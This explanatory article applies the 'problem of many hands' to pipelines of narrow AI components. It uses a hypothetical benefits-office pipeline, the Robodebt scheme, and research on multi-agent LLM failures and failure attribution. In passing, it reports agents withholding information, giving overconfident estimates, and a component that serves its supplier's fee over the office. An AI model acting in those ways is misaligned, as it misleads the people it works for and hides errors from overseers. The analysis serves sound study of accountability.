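# The problem of many hands in systems of narrow AI components

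## What is the problem of many hands, and what counts as a system of narrow AI components?

The problem of many hands, a problem in moral and political philosophy, arises when so many people contribute to an outcome that no one can fairly hold any individual responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named it in a 1980 article about government officials, and later writers have applied it to companies, engineering projects and artificial intelligence. In AI, it takes a particular form when an organisation assembles a process from several AI systems, each of which does one limited job and passes its output on. The systems may come from different companies. Each company knows its own product, but the combined process may produce a harmful result that none of them set out to create.

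TU Delft OpenCourseWare's *The Problem of Many Hands* introduces the problem to engineering students with a hypothetical case. One person does basic research on the atomic properties of a new fire-resistant material. A second uses it to design an outfit for firefighters, a third is the fire brigade director who hired the designer, and a fourth is in charge of cleaning the outfits. The material turns out to cause cancer after contact with washing powder, and a cleaner dies. The students learn that the four people's actions together led to the death and that none of them is responsible for it. But if a competent designer would have had the fabric washed and tested first, which the case doesn't specify, then the designer bears some responsibility.

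### Thompson's problem and his two tests

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) argued that many officials contribute in many ways to each decision of a modern government, which makes it hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any one of them. Moral philosophers who wrote about politics in the 1970s had tended to picture a lone leader facing a dilemma, but Thompson objected that modern government seldom works that way. He considered the two usual responses, hierarchical and collective responsibility, and held that both distort what responsibility means.

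Hierarchical responsibility falls on the person highest in the chain of authority. Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of anonymous graduate-student notes whose archivist does not vouch for their accuracy, lists Thompson's objections to it: political decisions rarely follow a clean chain of command, superiors have imperfect control over subordinates, and politicians readily accept "full responsibility" because the announcement tends to close the inquiry. Thompson (2014) returned to the last objection in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, writing that a leader who goes through this ritual typically suffers few consequences and that the search for other responsible people often stops there.

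Collective responsibility falls on every member of an organisation equally, or on the organisation as such, so it does not allow for degrees of individual responsibility. An official who argued against a bad policy and one who pushed it through are equally guilty or equally excused. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, accepted fining a company or condemning its conduct, and he doubted that it matters much in practice whether an organisation is truly a moral agent, since a fine deters and compensates either way. He objected to holding *only* the organisation responsible, because its members still feel the penalty and particular officials still have to carry out the reforms, which makes it necessary to ask who did what.

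Thompson's example of the harm is the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. The commission chose not to blame individuals, and one of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart. Its members wrote instead of a "failure of imagination" and of information that "was not shared". Thompson complained that such sentences don't identify who failed to share the information, so anyone who wanted to redesign the agencies would not know which posts to change.

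He replaced both models with personal responsibility. A person is morally responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions are a cause of it (the causal test) and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion (the volitional test). He then assessed officials' excuses against each test.

Under the ordinary causal test, a person is a cause of an outcome if it would not have happened but for what they did. Thompson added that passing this test makes someone one cause among many, not the main cause or responsible for the whole outcome, and that singling someone out takes a further judgement, often about what the person's position required. An oil executive may have contributed less to a disaster than the crew on the rig and still rank among its most important causes if his failures were a dereliction of duty.

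The other qualification deals with outcomes that would have happened anyway. Suppose two clerks each approve an unlawful payment and one approval is enough. Neither approval is necessary given the other, so the plain test counts neither clerk as a cause. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present, which makes both clerks causes. He also thought that whether a person can be named as a cause depends greatly on how the outcome is described. Investigators may be unable to name anyone who caused the environmental damage from an oil spill but still be able to name the people who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well.

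The volitional test allows for degrees, whereas the causal test sets only a threshold. Ignorance excuses people only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive who did not foresee a drilling crew's particular slip still meets the test if the executive should have known that such slips were likely, for instance because the crew had strong reasons to finish fast. Compulsion seldom means literal force. Officials who plead "I had no choice" usually mean that all their options were bad, like those of Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. They are still responsible for choosing among the options they had. In the case of the firefighters' outfit, more or less everyone involved meets the causal test, so the dispute is over who should have known that people would wash the outfit.

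The two tests identify more people as responsible than a bare statement of the problem suggests, and Thompson wanted investigators to apply the tests more thoroughly than they usually do. But he did not think the tests eliminate the problem. He conceded that even after every individual has taken the blame they deserve, the harm from a financial crisis or an oil spill can exceed the sum of what the individuals did wrong.

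### When the collective is responsible and its members are not

In their 2015 book *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart define the problem as a situation in which it is reasonable to hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome but unreasonable to hold any of the individuals responsible for it. This is a stronger claim than Thompson's original one. He wrote that it is difficult "even in principle" to identify who is responsible, which allows for a responsible person whom nobody has found. The 2015 definition rules out such a person, so a better investigation would not find one.

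The definition also requires a collective that can bear responsibility. Van de Poel and his co-authors recognise organised groups, people engaged in joint action, and "occasional collections", whose members share no aim but could reasonably be expected to organise to prevent a harm. Their example of an occasional collection is the individual farmers, agricultural organisations, ministry of agriculture and European Community involved in a manure-processing facility in the Netherlands. Companies whose AI products end up in the same process look most like an occasional collection. If nobody could reasonably have expected them to organise, there is no responsible collective and, strictly, no problem of many hands in the 2015 sense. Victims of the harm may still think that someone ought to answer for it. The broader term for such a case is a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which someone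 should be responsible although no one meets the conditions for responsibility.

Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, distinguish two problems that Thompson's phrase covers. In fragmentation, responsibility exists but is scattered. In a responsibility void, several people's actions lead to a state of affairs for which none of them is responsible. Their example is a pair of friends who agree to meet, forget to settle on one of two equally likely places, and miss each other. Each friend is responsible for going where he or she went, but neither is responsible for the failed meeting, because neither could have made it less likely by choosing differently.

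Under fragmentation, people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. For example, a hiring committee splits evenly over three candidates, and the chair's vote decides for Ben, a social choice theorist. The member who voted for Alice, another social choice theorist, shares responsibility for the hiring of a social choice theorist but not for the hiring of a man. The member who voted for Charlie, an econometrician, shares responsibility for the hiring of a man but not for the hiring of a social choice theorist. Someone needs to put these partial responsibilities together, whereas in a void someone needs to take on a responsibility that nobody has.

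### What "responsible" can mean

Arguments about responsibility for AI often go wrong because people mean different things by "responsible". In *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) distinguish four senses of the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

| Sense | What it means | Can an AI system bear it? |
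|---|---|---|
| Causal | A is a cause of O, perhaps one of many | Yes |
| Role | A's position carries tasks, moral duties or legal duties | Tasks only |
| Legal liability | The law can punish A for O or make A pay compensation | No |
| Moral | O came about through A's voluntary agency; A deserves blame if A also fell short of a duty or a standard of care | No |

For the causal sense they suggest the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition is a cause of an outcome if it belonged to a set of conditions that were all present and together sufficient for the outcome, but would not have been sufficient without it. If a committee needs three votes out of five to pass a motion and all five members vote yes, removing any one vote would not stop the motion, so no vote meets the but-for test. Yet any three votes are enough and two are not, so each vote is a necessary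 element of some sufficient set, and every member is a cause. When an outcome comes from a chain of AI systems, this broad test counts many actors as causes, including the systems themselves.

Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as necessary but not sufficient for either legal liability or moral responsibility. Similarly, a person whose role gave them a duty is not necessarily liable or blameworthy, because other conditions must also hold. Legal liability and moral responsibility can also fall on different parties. Under strict liability for defective products, for example, a manufacturer can owe compensation without being morally at fault.

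They argue that AI systems cannot be morally responsible because such systems are not voluntary actors, meaning that they cannot choose not to act as they do. Other philosophers point to a lack of sentience, consciousness or understanding, and no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person. The law does recognise institutions as persons, and Porter and colleagues also accept them as moral agents, but only in a weak sense that ultimately reduces to the agency of their human members. They offer this as a simplification, but it seems to conflict with the 2015 definition of many hands. If an institution's moral agency is only that of its members, it is hard to see how the institution could be responsible when none of them is.

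Accountability is the duty to explain a result to others and to accept the consequences. Thompson wants it to follow responsibility, so that the people who answer for a result are those who contributed to it. An organisation can separate the two by appointing someone to answer for results they did nothing to cause.

Responsibility in the role sense exists before anything has gone wrong. Van de Poel and his co-authors likewise distinguish two forward-looking kinds of responsibility (obligation and virtue) from three backward-looking kinds (accountability, blameworthiness and liability), and they describe a version of the many-hands problem for each. One version can therefore be present on the day a system starts work, when every part has someone assigned to look after it but nobody is assigned to look after the whole.

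### Components and pipelines

Much early writing about advanced AI imagined a single agent with its own goals and the ability to do almost anything. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) set out an alternative that he called comprehensive AI services. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. His model case is language translation, a task that ends once the system has produced the translated text. A good translation system may draw on deep knowledge of history, chemistry or psychology, but it applies that knowledge to the text it is given, and the task does not require it to make plans about the future of the world.

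A high-level service uses narrower ones, which may in turn use even narrower ones, so a single system can be both a provider and a client. Some services exist to coordinate others. Because developing new services is itself a service, Drexler argues that a large enough collection of services with bounded tasks, if it can keep extending itself, could collectively do whatever a general artificial agent could do.

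Drexler denied that the collection would therefore be an agent. Decision theorists call an agent rational, in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, when its preferences are consistent enough that it can be described as maximising a utility function, a numerical score over outcomes. Each service might meet that standard for its own small task, but it does not follow that the whole system maximises anything. He concluded that a system of competing service providers "cannot usefully be regarded" as a unitary agent.

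In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) drew Drexler's model of AI services as a diagram in which one service's output can become another's input. One service might supply a model of the world, another might plan, and a third might make decisions. Each has limited resources and a short-term objective, but together they can be very competent. The diagrams assume agents that pursue objectives, and Everitt and colleagues found that a system of services as a whole does not fit naturally into that view.

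Drexler sees the lack of a unified agent as an advantage, since it removes the powerful machine with long-range plans that worried many of his colleagues. But it also makes responsibility harder to assign. When a single agent does a whole job, an investigator can start by asking what it was trying to do, whereas a collection of services may have no aim of its own. Any purpose it serves has to come from the people who put it together.

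A component, which Drexler calls a "service", is an AI system that does a bounded task and passes on its output. It can be a general model confined to one role. Components form a pipeline when the output of one is the input of another. The aggregate result is the effect of the whole pipeline on the world, not the output of any one component. Five copies of the same model with five different job descriptions are a system of narrow components, but one general agent that receives the instruction "recover overpaid benefits" and works out everything else for itself is not. A pipeline can also contain an orchestrator, a component that hands out subtasks and collects the results, whether or not it understands what the results are for.

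Drexler's report appeared before general language models came into wide use. A single model can now translate, summarise documents, write code and answer medical questions, and developers fit it to one job by training it further or giving it written instructions. Many present systems therefore use models with broad abilities in narrow roles. A language model assigned to copy one figure from a form could also read the rest of the form, and it might be able to recognise that the figure makes no sense, but its instructions may give it no way to report the problem. A special-purpose system has a narrow role because it can do little else, whereas people chose the limits on a general model's role and could have chosen different ones.

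### A benefits office with four components

Imagine a benefits office that wants to find people whom it has paid too much. It buys four components, each from a different supplier, and connects them in a fixed order:

- The **Reader** extracts the income that a claimant has declared from the claimant's forms.
- The **Matcher** compares this declared income with employers' annual records.
- The **Assessor** takes the comparison and computes the claimant's debt, if there is one.
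- The **Collector** sends the claimant a demand for the money.

The Reader and the Collector are general language models with narrow instructions, while the Matcher and the Assessor are special-purpose systems that can do only their own tasks. Each supplier has tested its component and promised in its contract that the component will do its task to an agreed standard. The office's purchasing staff chose the products, its technicians wrote the code that connects them, and a senior official approved the launch after reading four test reports, one for each component.

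Each component has a task but no duties. Each supplier has contractual duties that concern only its own product, and the office has legal and moral duties towards the people who claim benefits from it. The office has not named an owner, meaning a person or organisation designated to answer for the aggregate result. It also lacks an integrating agent, meaning a person, organisation or AI system that sees the whole pipeline, has a goal for it and can settle conflicts between its components. The technicians come closest, but their job ends once data flows from one component to the next. Claimants know nothing of these arrangements and receive a letter with an amount and a date by which to pay.

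## How can every component do its job and the result still be harmful or incoherent?

Suppose the benefits office cuts a claimant's benefit for the month by 0.50 for every 1 she earns that month. One claimant earned 3,000 a month from January to April, then lost her job and lived on benefit from May to December with no earnings. She declared all of this correctly. Her employer's annual record shows a total of 12,000 but not the months in which she earned it. The four components process her case in order.

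| Component | Task in its contract | Output for this claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Extract the income declared for each month on benefit | 0 a month, May to December |
| Matcher | Spread the annual total evenly over the year and subtract the declared income | 12,000 ÷ 12 − 0 = 1,000 a month undeclared |
| Assessor | Take 50% of the undeclared income for each month on benefit | 1,000 × 50% × 8 months = 4,000 |
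| Collector | Demand the assessed amount | A letter demanding 4,000 |

She actually owes nothing, because she earned nothing in any month for which the office paid her. Yet each component met its specification and would pass its supplier's tests again. Testing the whole pipeline would not reveal the mistake either if the testers used only the records of people with steady jobs.

The pipeline would treat two other claimants the same way. The first earned 1,000 in every month of the year and declared none of it while on benefit from May to December. He owes 4,000, which is what the pipeline charges him. The second had no work until September, then earned 3,000 a month through December and declared none of it. If her benefit was at least 1,500 a month, she owes 6,000, but the pipeline again charges 4,000. All three people have an annual total of 12,000, eight months on benefit and no declared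 income for those months. They differ only in what they earned each month, which the pipeline never receives as input.

### Robodebt

Australia's government made this mistake on a national scale. Under the Robodebt scheme, which began with pilots in 2015, a government department compared the income that benefit recipients had declared with their employers' annual figures from the tax office. If a recipient did not explain a discrepancy, or confirmed the annual figure, the system spread that figure evenly over fortnights and raised a debt, although the law based entitlement on actual fortnightly income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in its overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints. The government refunded 746 million Australian dollars to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of 1.751 billion. Robodebt involved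 no machine learning, and iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission describing it as "a system of business rules".

Robodebt is a real case of this arithmetic, but unlike the four components, some of the people who ran it knew about the flaw. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might conflict with the law, and the commission found dishonesty and collusion to keep the scheme's lack of a legal basis from coming to light.

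### How working parts produce a harmful whole

The office wants every demand to match what the claimant owes, but no component's specification includes this requirement. Testing the components shows only that the Reader extracts, the Matcher divides and subtracts, the Assessor multiplies and the Collector writes letters. Together, the four specifications guarantee a correct demand if claimants earn the same amount every month, but not otherwise. No supplier promised that earnings would be steady, and nobody at the office had the job of checking.

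In Australia, the premise that people's earnings were stable was almost always false. ANU's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* describes an analysis of government data that the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford did for the Royal Commission. He found that almost nobody with earnings had completely stable ones. Many people also received benefits for only part of the year.

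It may also be nobody's job to limit the total number of errors. Suppose each of the four contracts allows its component to be wrong in 5% of cases. If the errors are independent and never cancel out, the pipeline is right in 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of cases. Nearly one claimant in five gets a wrong result even though every supplier has met its contract.

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, argue that a system can behave badly when its components behave well, and vice versa, so people should judge effects at the level of the whole system. They define behaviour as emergent when it arises from the interaction of components and nobody could deduce it from the components taken singly. The demand for 4,000 is a borderline case at most, since anyone who had read all four specifications and knew how claimants earn their money could have predicted it by hand.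 Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, similarly argue that Robodebt's algorithm was simple enough for its harms to be entirely predictable from the outset. Even a simple system can produce a harmful overall result if nobody compares its components' specifications.

A second source of trouble is mismatched assumptions at an interface, the point where one component's output becomes another's input. The Matcher's "1,000 a month" is an average, but the Assessor treats it as what the claimant earned in each month. Each interpretation makes sense within its own component.

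Whether a figure is good enough depends on how the next step uses it, as Robodebt shows. Australian officials had compared tax and benefit records for years before the scheme, but a discrepancy only led a compliance officer to check the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 such files a year, chosen for the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. An annual figure was good enough to prompt a check. Under Robodebt, the same comparison became sufficient grounds for a debt. A supplier who had built and tested a Matcher for the old process could have sold it unchanged for the new one.

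Similar mismatches occur between language-model agents, which are language models that work through a task in several steps and can often use other software. *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of research on systems of these agents, summarises a scheme that sorts hand-off failures into four types: data gap, referential drift, signal corruption and capability gap. The benefits case looks like a data gap combined with referential drift, because the months are missing and "monthly income" changes meaning during the hand-off.

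Later components can also make a weak result look stronger than it is. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes several agents that worked in sequence to estimate a probability. The later agents did not check whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence, and the sequence ended in a confident estimate. This was a single case, but the benefits letter has the same defect, because it gives the claimant an exact amount without mentioning that the amount began as an average.

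Feedback loops arise when a component's output changes the data that it or another component receives later. Suppose the office adds a component that selects claimants for checking and trains it on past cases, counting a debt as real if the claimant paid. Of every 100 seasonal workers who receive a wrong demand, 60 pay, because they have lost their payslips or are afraid of debt collectors. The trained component therefore rates seasonal workers as likely to owe money and selects more of them. More of them pay, and their payments are used in the next round of training. The component predicts payment accurately, as its developers trained it to do. The Royal Commission had no doubt that some people in Australia paid money they did not owe because they were in no position, practically or psychologically, to prove otherwise.

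Loops can also form between machines that never exchange data. A heater set to keep a room above 22 degrees and an air conditioner set to keep it below 20 will work against each other all day, although neither is broken. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), which argues that autonomous AI systems need human judgement at certain points, cites earlier research on hidden feedback loops and on accidents among controllers that all work as designed. It concludes that checks on each component cannot replace checks on the system. When components interact this way, repairing one can make the combined result worse.

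A pipeline may also make a trade-off that none of its components represents. If the office demands money on weak evidence, it recovers more overpayments but also charges more people who owe nothing. Suppose the Matcher's contract rewards its supplier for finding discrepancies, and the Collector's contract rewards money recovered per letter. Neither contract accounts for the harm to someone who receives a wrong demand, so the pipeline in effect gives that harm a weight of zero, even though nobody at the office decided that it should. A single official who handled the whole case might have weighed the two concerns badly, but would at least have been aware of both.

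In Robodebt, staff made one such trade-off deliberately. They left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to make recipients respond online, because the expected savings depended on it. The benefits office could end up with the same letter without anyone intending it. If the Collector's developers adjusted its wording to reduce phone calls, the telephone number might be the first thing removed.

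### Consistent components, inconsistent system

The demand for 4,000 is wrong but not self-contradictory. A system can also give a self-contradictory answer even when every component is consistent. The standard example is the discursive dilemma, a paradox about majority voting on connected questions.

Suppose the office replaces the Assessor with three components from different suppliers and follows the majority. A claimant has received a payment, and the components must judge three statements:

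- **P:** The payment fell in a month when the claimant was on benefit.
- **Q:** The payment was earnings (and not, for example, a loan from a relative).
- **P and Q:** Both are true, so the claimant owes money.

| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Component 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Component 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each component's three answers are consistent. Component 2 classifies the payment as a loan, and Component 3 dates it to before the benefit began, so both correctly reject the conjunction. But the majority accepts P, accepts Q and rejects "P and Q". A letter reporting all three votes would tell the claimant that she had earnings while on benefit, that such earnings create a debt, and that she has no debt.

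The office could avoid the contradiction by having the components vote only on P and on Q and deriving the conclusion from the results, in which case she owes money. It could also have them vote only on the conclusion, and then she owes nothing. Both procedures are coherent, but they give opposite answers from the same judgements, so whoever writes the code that combines the votes decides the case, perhaps without realising it. A better voting rule would not solve the problem in general, because the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that any method of combining judgements that meets a few natural conditions can produce such inconsistencies.

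Goals can fail to combine in the same way, which is one reason why Drexler's rational services need not add up to a system that maximises anything. Suppose three components rank the ways of handling a doubtful case:

- **Component 1:** demand the money, then ask for payslips, then drop the case.
- **Component 2:** ask for payslips, then drop the case, then demand the money.
- **Component 3:** drop the case, then demand the money, then ask for payslips.

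Each component's ranking is consistent, so a utility function can represent it by scoring the top option 3, the next 2 and the last 1. But two of the three components rank demanding above asking, two rank asking above dropping, and two rank dropping above demanding. No utility function for the whole system can represent these majorities, because demanding would have to score higher than asking, asking higher than dropping, and dropping higher than demanding.

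The order of the votes then determines the outcome. If the system first compares demanding with asking, demanding wins and then loses to dropping, so the claimant hears nothing more. If it first compares asking with dropping, asking wins and then loses to demanding, so she gets a bill. An investigator could identify a clear goal for each of the three components but none for the system as a whole.

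### How often failures lie between agents

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) examines seven systems and frameworks in which several language-model agents work together. In one of them, ChatDev, the agents play roles in a software company and pass work through design, coding and quality control. A run counted as a failure if the system did not achieve its task. Six of the systems, tested on different sets of tasks, failed in 41% to about 87% of runs.

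To find out why, human annotators read about 150 traces, which are complete records of what the agents wrote and did during a task. They started without a list of faults and built one as they read. Three of them then labelled the same traces independently. Their agreement was weak at first, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They revised their definitions until it reached 0.88. The resulting taxonomy, called MAST, has 14 kinds of failure. A language model then used these definitions to label most of the final collection of 1,642 traces. In an earlier check, its kappa with the human experts was 0.77.

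| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | An agent disobeys the task's requirements, repeats steps or does not know when to stop |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 32.3% | An agent withholds information, ignores another agent's input or fails to ask for clarification |
| Task verification | 23.5% | The agents stop too early, or check the result incompletely or wrongly |

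The 32.3% share for inter-agent misalignment overstates how often agents failed each other. It includes 13.2 percentage points for "reasoning-action mismatch", a fault within one agent, whose actions don't match its own reasoning. Without it, about 19% of the failures lie between agents. Some failures in the other two categories may not belong to any single agent either, for example when the designers gave nobody the job of checking the finished product, so a fifth is a cautious estimate of the share that doesn't belong to any one agent. An earlier version of the paper, with a little over 200 traces, had the three categories in the same order, at about 42%, 37% and 21%.

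Cemri and colleagues compare these systems to human organisations, which can fail catastrophically even when their members are highly capable. They conjecture that better models alone will not solve the problem. In their trials, changes to the agents' roles and the system's structure improved ChatDev's results by up to 15.6% but did not make it reliable. However, they studied models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3 generation, which current models have far surpassed, so the percentages may no longer hold. A stronger model in the Assessor's role might well recognise that it had been given an average, but it would still need the monthly figures or permission to ask for them.

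In the survey for *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), several practitioners reported agents that misread each other's messages or waited on each other in a circle. One respondent thought that coordination between agents caused bigger problems than failures of individual tools.

The systems in the MAST study also differ from the benefits office because their agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends the taxonomy to agents that have different principals (the people or organisations they act for) and hold information that the others cannot see. Some kinds of failure carry over unchanged, some become more acute, and others have no counterpart in MAST because they can arise only under conditions such as separate principals or private information. The same act can also serve one principal well and be a failure for another.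 If the Matcher's supplier earned a fee for every discrepancy, a Matcher that reported as many as possible would benefit the supplier but serve the office badly.

MAST would probably miss the benefits case if the office defined the task as sending out demands, because the pipeline completes that task. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines silent failures like this in an agent system in everyday use. No task visibly failed, every automatic detector showed normal operation, and the faults were discovered hours to months later. In the benefits office, all four components would report success, and the first sign of a problem would be a complaint from a claimant billed for 4,000.

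## Can a bad result be traced to the component that caused it?

Suppose the claimant who received the demand for 4,000 complains, and the benefits office accepts that she owes nothing. Its technicians have the output of all four components on file and want to know which one to repair. Failure attribution is the task of finding which component, and which of its steps, caused a failure. An obvious method is to repair one component, run the case again and see whether the result is right.

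### Repairing one component at a time

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, tried this on a system that wrote captions for photographs. It had three components, which its developers had trained separately:

- The **Visual Detector** listed words for what it recognised in the photo, with a score for each word.
- The **Language Model** composed the 500 likeliest captions from those words, without access to the photo.
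- The **Caption Reranker** compared the captions with the photo and chose one.

The researchers paid crowdworkers to simulate repairs to the components, because they could not build better versions just to test the effect. For the Visual Detector, workers looked at the photo and corrected the list of words. For the Language Model, they marked captions that were clumsy or described something implausible, without seeing the photo. For the Caption Reranker, they chose the best of its top ten captions. The researchers then put the corrected output back into the system, ran the remaining components and had workers rate the final caption, repeating this for 1,000 photos.

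| Repaired component | Satisfactory captions | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Visual Detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language Model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Caption Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

The system's designers wrongly expected repairs to the Visual Detector to help more than repairs to the Caption Reranker. The gains from repairing the three components separately add up to 27.5 points, but repairing them all together gained 29.1, so 1.6 points can't be attributed to any single component. This small difference can hide larger interactions, because repairs that only work together push the joint gain above the sum, repairs that duplicate each other pull it below, and the two effects can cancel out.

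Nushi and colleagues call such interactions entanglement. In one case, the Visual Detector listed a blender that was not in the photo, with a low score of 0.57. The Language Model wrote an implausible sentence about the blender, and the Caption Reranker chose that sentence despite the low score. All three components contributed to the mistake, and the researchers concluded that nobody could separate their effects.

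A repair can even make the result worse. For a photo of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the Visual Detector wrongly listed a computer. When the list contained only correct words, the Language Model gave a teddy bear with glasses a low probability and produced a caption about a person instead, which was less accurate than the original. When workers corrected only the words for activities, the share of satisfactory captions fell from 57.8% to 57.1%, a difference of seven photos that could be chance. About a fifth of the activities on the original lists were wrong, but a technician who relied on this test alone would have left them uncorrected.

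Tracing a failure to one component remains difficult even with statistics over many runs. Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, tested a railway vision system in which an object detector passes signs and signals to specialised classifiers. They added fog, snow and other disturbances to photos and checked whether each component's output stayed consistent with its output for the clean photo. They gave each component a score that rises with the share of system failures in which it broke its own consistency rule. The detector had the highest score under all ten disturbances they list. They warn against simply blaming the first component that visibly fails, because an earlier one may have passed on an error too subtle to break its own rule.

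Their method counts a run as a failure only if at least one component breaks its rule. In the benefits office, where the rules would presumably come from the four contracts, it would record no failure.

### The decisive error

In the claimant's case, any one of three corrections would have prevented the demand. The technicians could replace the Matcher's figure of 1,000 a month with 0, the Assessor's debt of 4,000 with 0, or the Collector's demand with a letter that contains no demand for payment. Only the Reader's output needs no correction.

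Researchers who study language-model agents have a rule for such cases. A failed run leaves a transcript of numbered steps, each by one agent. A step contains a decisive error if correcting it would turn the failure into a success, with all earlier steps unchanged and later ones free to adapt. If several steps qualify, the earliest counts as the cause. Write Z(τ) = 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run with step t corrected. For a failed run, the decisive error is then at

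t* = min { t : Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }.

By this definition, the decisive error in the claimant's case is the Matcher's.

This is the ordinary causal test that Thompson started from, plus a rule for choosing among the causes. If two errors are each enough to spoil the result, it misses both, as the ordinary test does.

In 2025, researchers released Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators named the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run, and language models then tried to identify both from the transcript. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) cites initial accuracies of 25.5% and 8.8% for identifying the step on the benchmark's two parts.

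It is not always clear which component caused a failure. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that failed because the result broke a limit of a five-minute walk. The orchestrator had dealt with the limit at step 14, but a web-searching agent overlooked it at step 16. A reader could blame the orchestrator for not passing the limit on properly or the searcher for neglecting it. The paper's method, which first reconstructs how the steps depend on one another, agreed with the annotators on the responsible agent in 77.6% of runs from hand-built systems, but on the responsible step in only 29.3%.

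Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Who&When Pro*, avoided the need for human judgement by creating failures whose cause they knew. They replayed a successful run exactly up to some step and inserted an error there. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept the altered run only if it failed. This gave them 12,326 failed runs, each with a decisive step established by experiment.

However, inserted errors may be easier to recognise than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) compares the language model GPT-4.1 with a simple classifier based on word frequencies, using a test set that contains both kinds. The classifier was right in 65.7% of cases with inserted errors but only 20.0% of those with natural errors, while GPT-4.1 was right in 48.1% and 54.5% respectively. The classifier cannot follow an argument, so the inserted errors probably contained telltale wording.

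### Auditing the handoffs

Many attribution methods trace where a piece of information came from. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) argues that this is not enough, because an agent can misread a correct source or faithfully repeat a wrong one. In the paper's example, several agents had to find the two birthplaces of American presidents that lie farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent read this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. Tracing the source alone would not reveal this mistake, because the source was correct.

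BLADE uses a language model to examine a failed run in three stages:

1. For each step, the model estimates which earlier step it depends on, repeats, contradicts or repairs.
2. For each step, BLADE selects at most two likely sources, and the model judges how the step used them. The use may be faithful, it may introduce an error (a "breach", such as a misreading or an unchecked assumption), or it may pass on or repair an existing error.
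3. The model reads the whole transcript again together with these findings and names the decisive step. It can choose any step, including one without a finding.

Guo and colleagues tested BLADE on 1,228 failed runs. The last three rows of the table are for multi-agent systems from *Who&When Pro*: Magentic-One; DyLAN, whose agents debate; and MetaGPT, whose agents work in a pipeline.

| Runs | Errors | Correct agent | Correct step | Correct step without BLADE's findings |
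|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-built | Natural | 58.6% | 31.0% | 24.1% |
| Who&When, automatically generated | Natural | 66.7% | 54.0% | 50.0% |
| Magentic-One | Inserted | 84.0% | 80.9% | 78.7% |
| DyLAN | Inserted | 59.2% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| MetaGPT | Inserted | 65.4% | 65.4% | 54.3% |

The audits help everywhere, but on natural failures in hand-built systems BLADE still identifies the wrong step more than two-thirds of the time. A breach is also a much weaker clue for these failures. Only 11.9% of the decisions with a breach were the decisive step in the Who&When runs, compared with 59.5% in the Magentic-One runs.

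In the benefits office, an audit of this kind would probably find a breach at the Assessor, which treats an average as actual monthly earnings. The definition of a decisive error picks out the Matcher instead, because its step comes earlier. The technicians would need to decide whether they were looking for a breach or a decisive error.

Naagarajan and Streif raise a more basic doubt about such accuracies. On the data they examined, a rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time. They also looked at 596 failures of agents that handled simulated airline and retail customers, and replayed the agents' actions to find the point after which success was no longer possible. There was such a point in 66 of the failures, or 11.1%. In most of the others, the agent stopped or handed the task to a human while it could still have succeeded. Annotators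 who must name a step for such an omission tend to name the last one, which is why the rule does so well. An omission can also be spread over a whole run, as when the benefits office failed to ask for payslips because no component had the job of asking.

### Why reading a transcript cannot establish a cause

BLADE and similar methods read a finished transcript and infer what would have happened if a step had been different. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that this cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. They note that verification failures, one of the three categories in the MAST taxonomy, are also common in successful runs. The share that Cemri and colleagues report for that category therefore reflects what labellers saw in failed runs, not how many of those runs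 would have succeeded with better checking.

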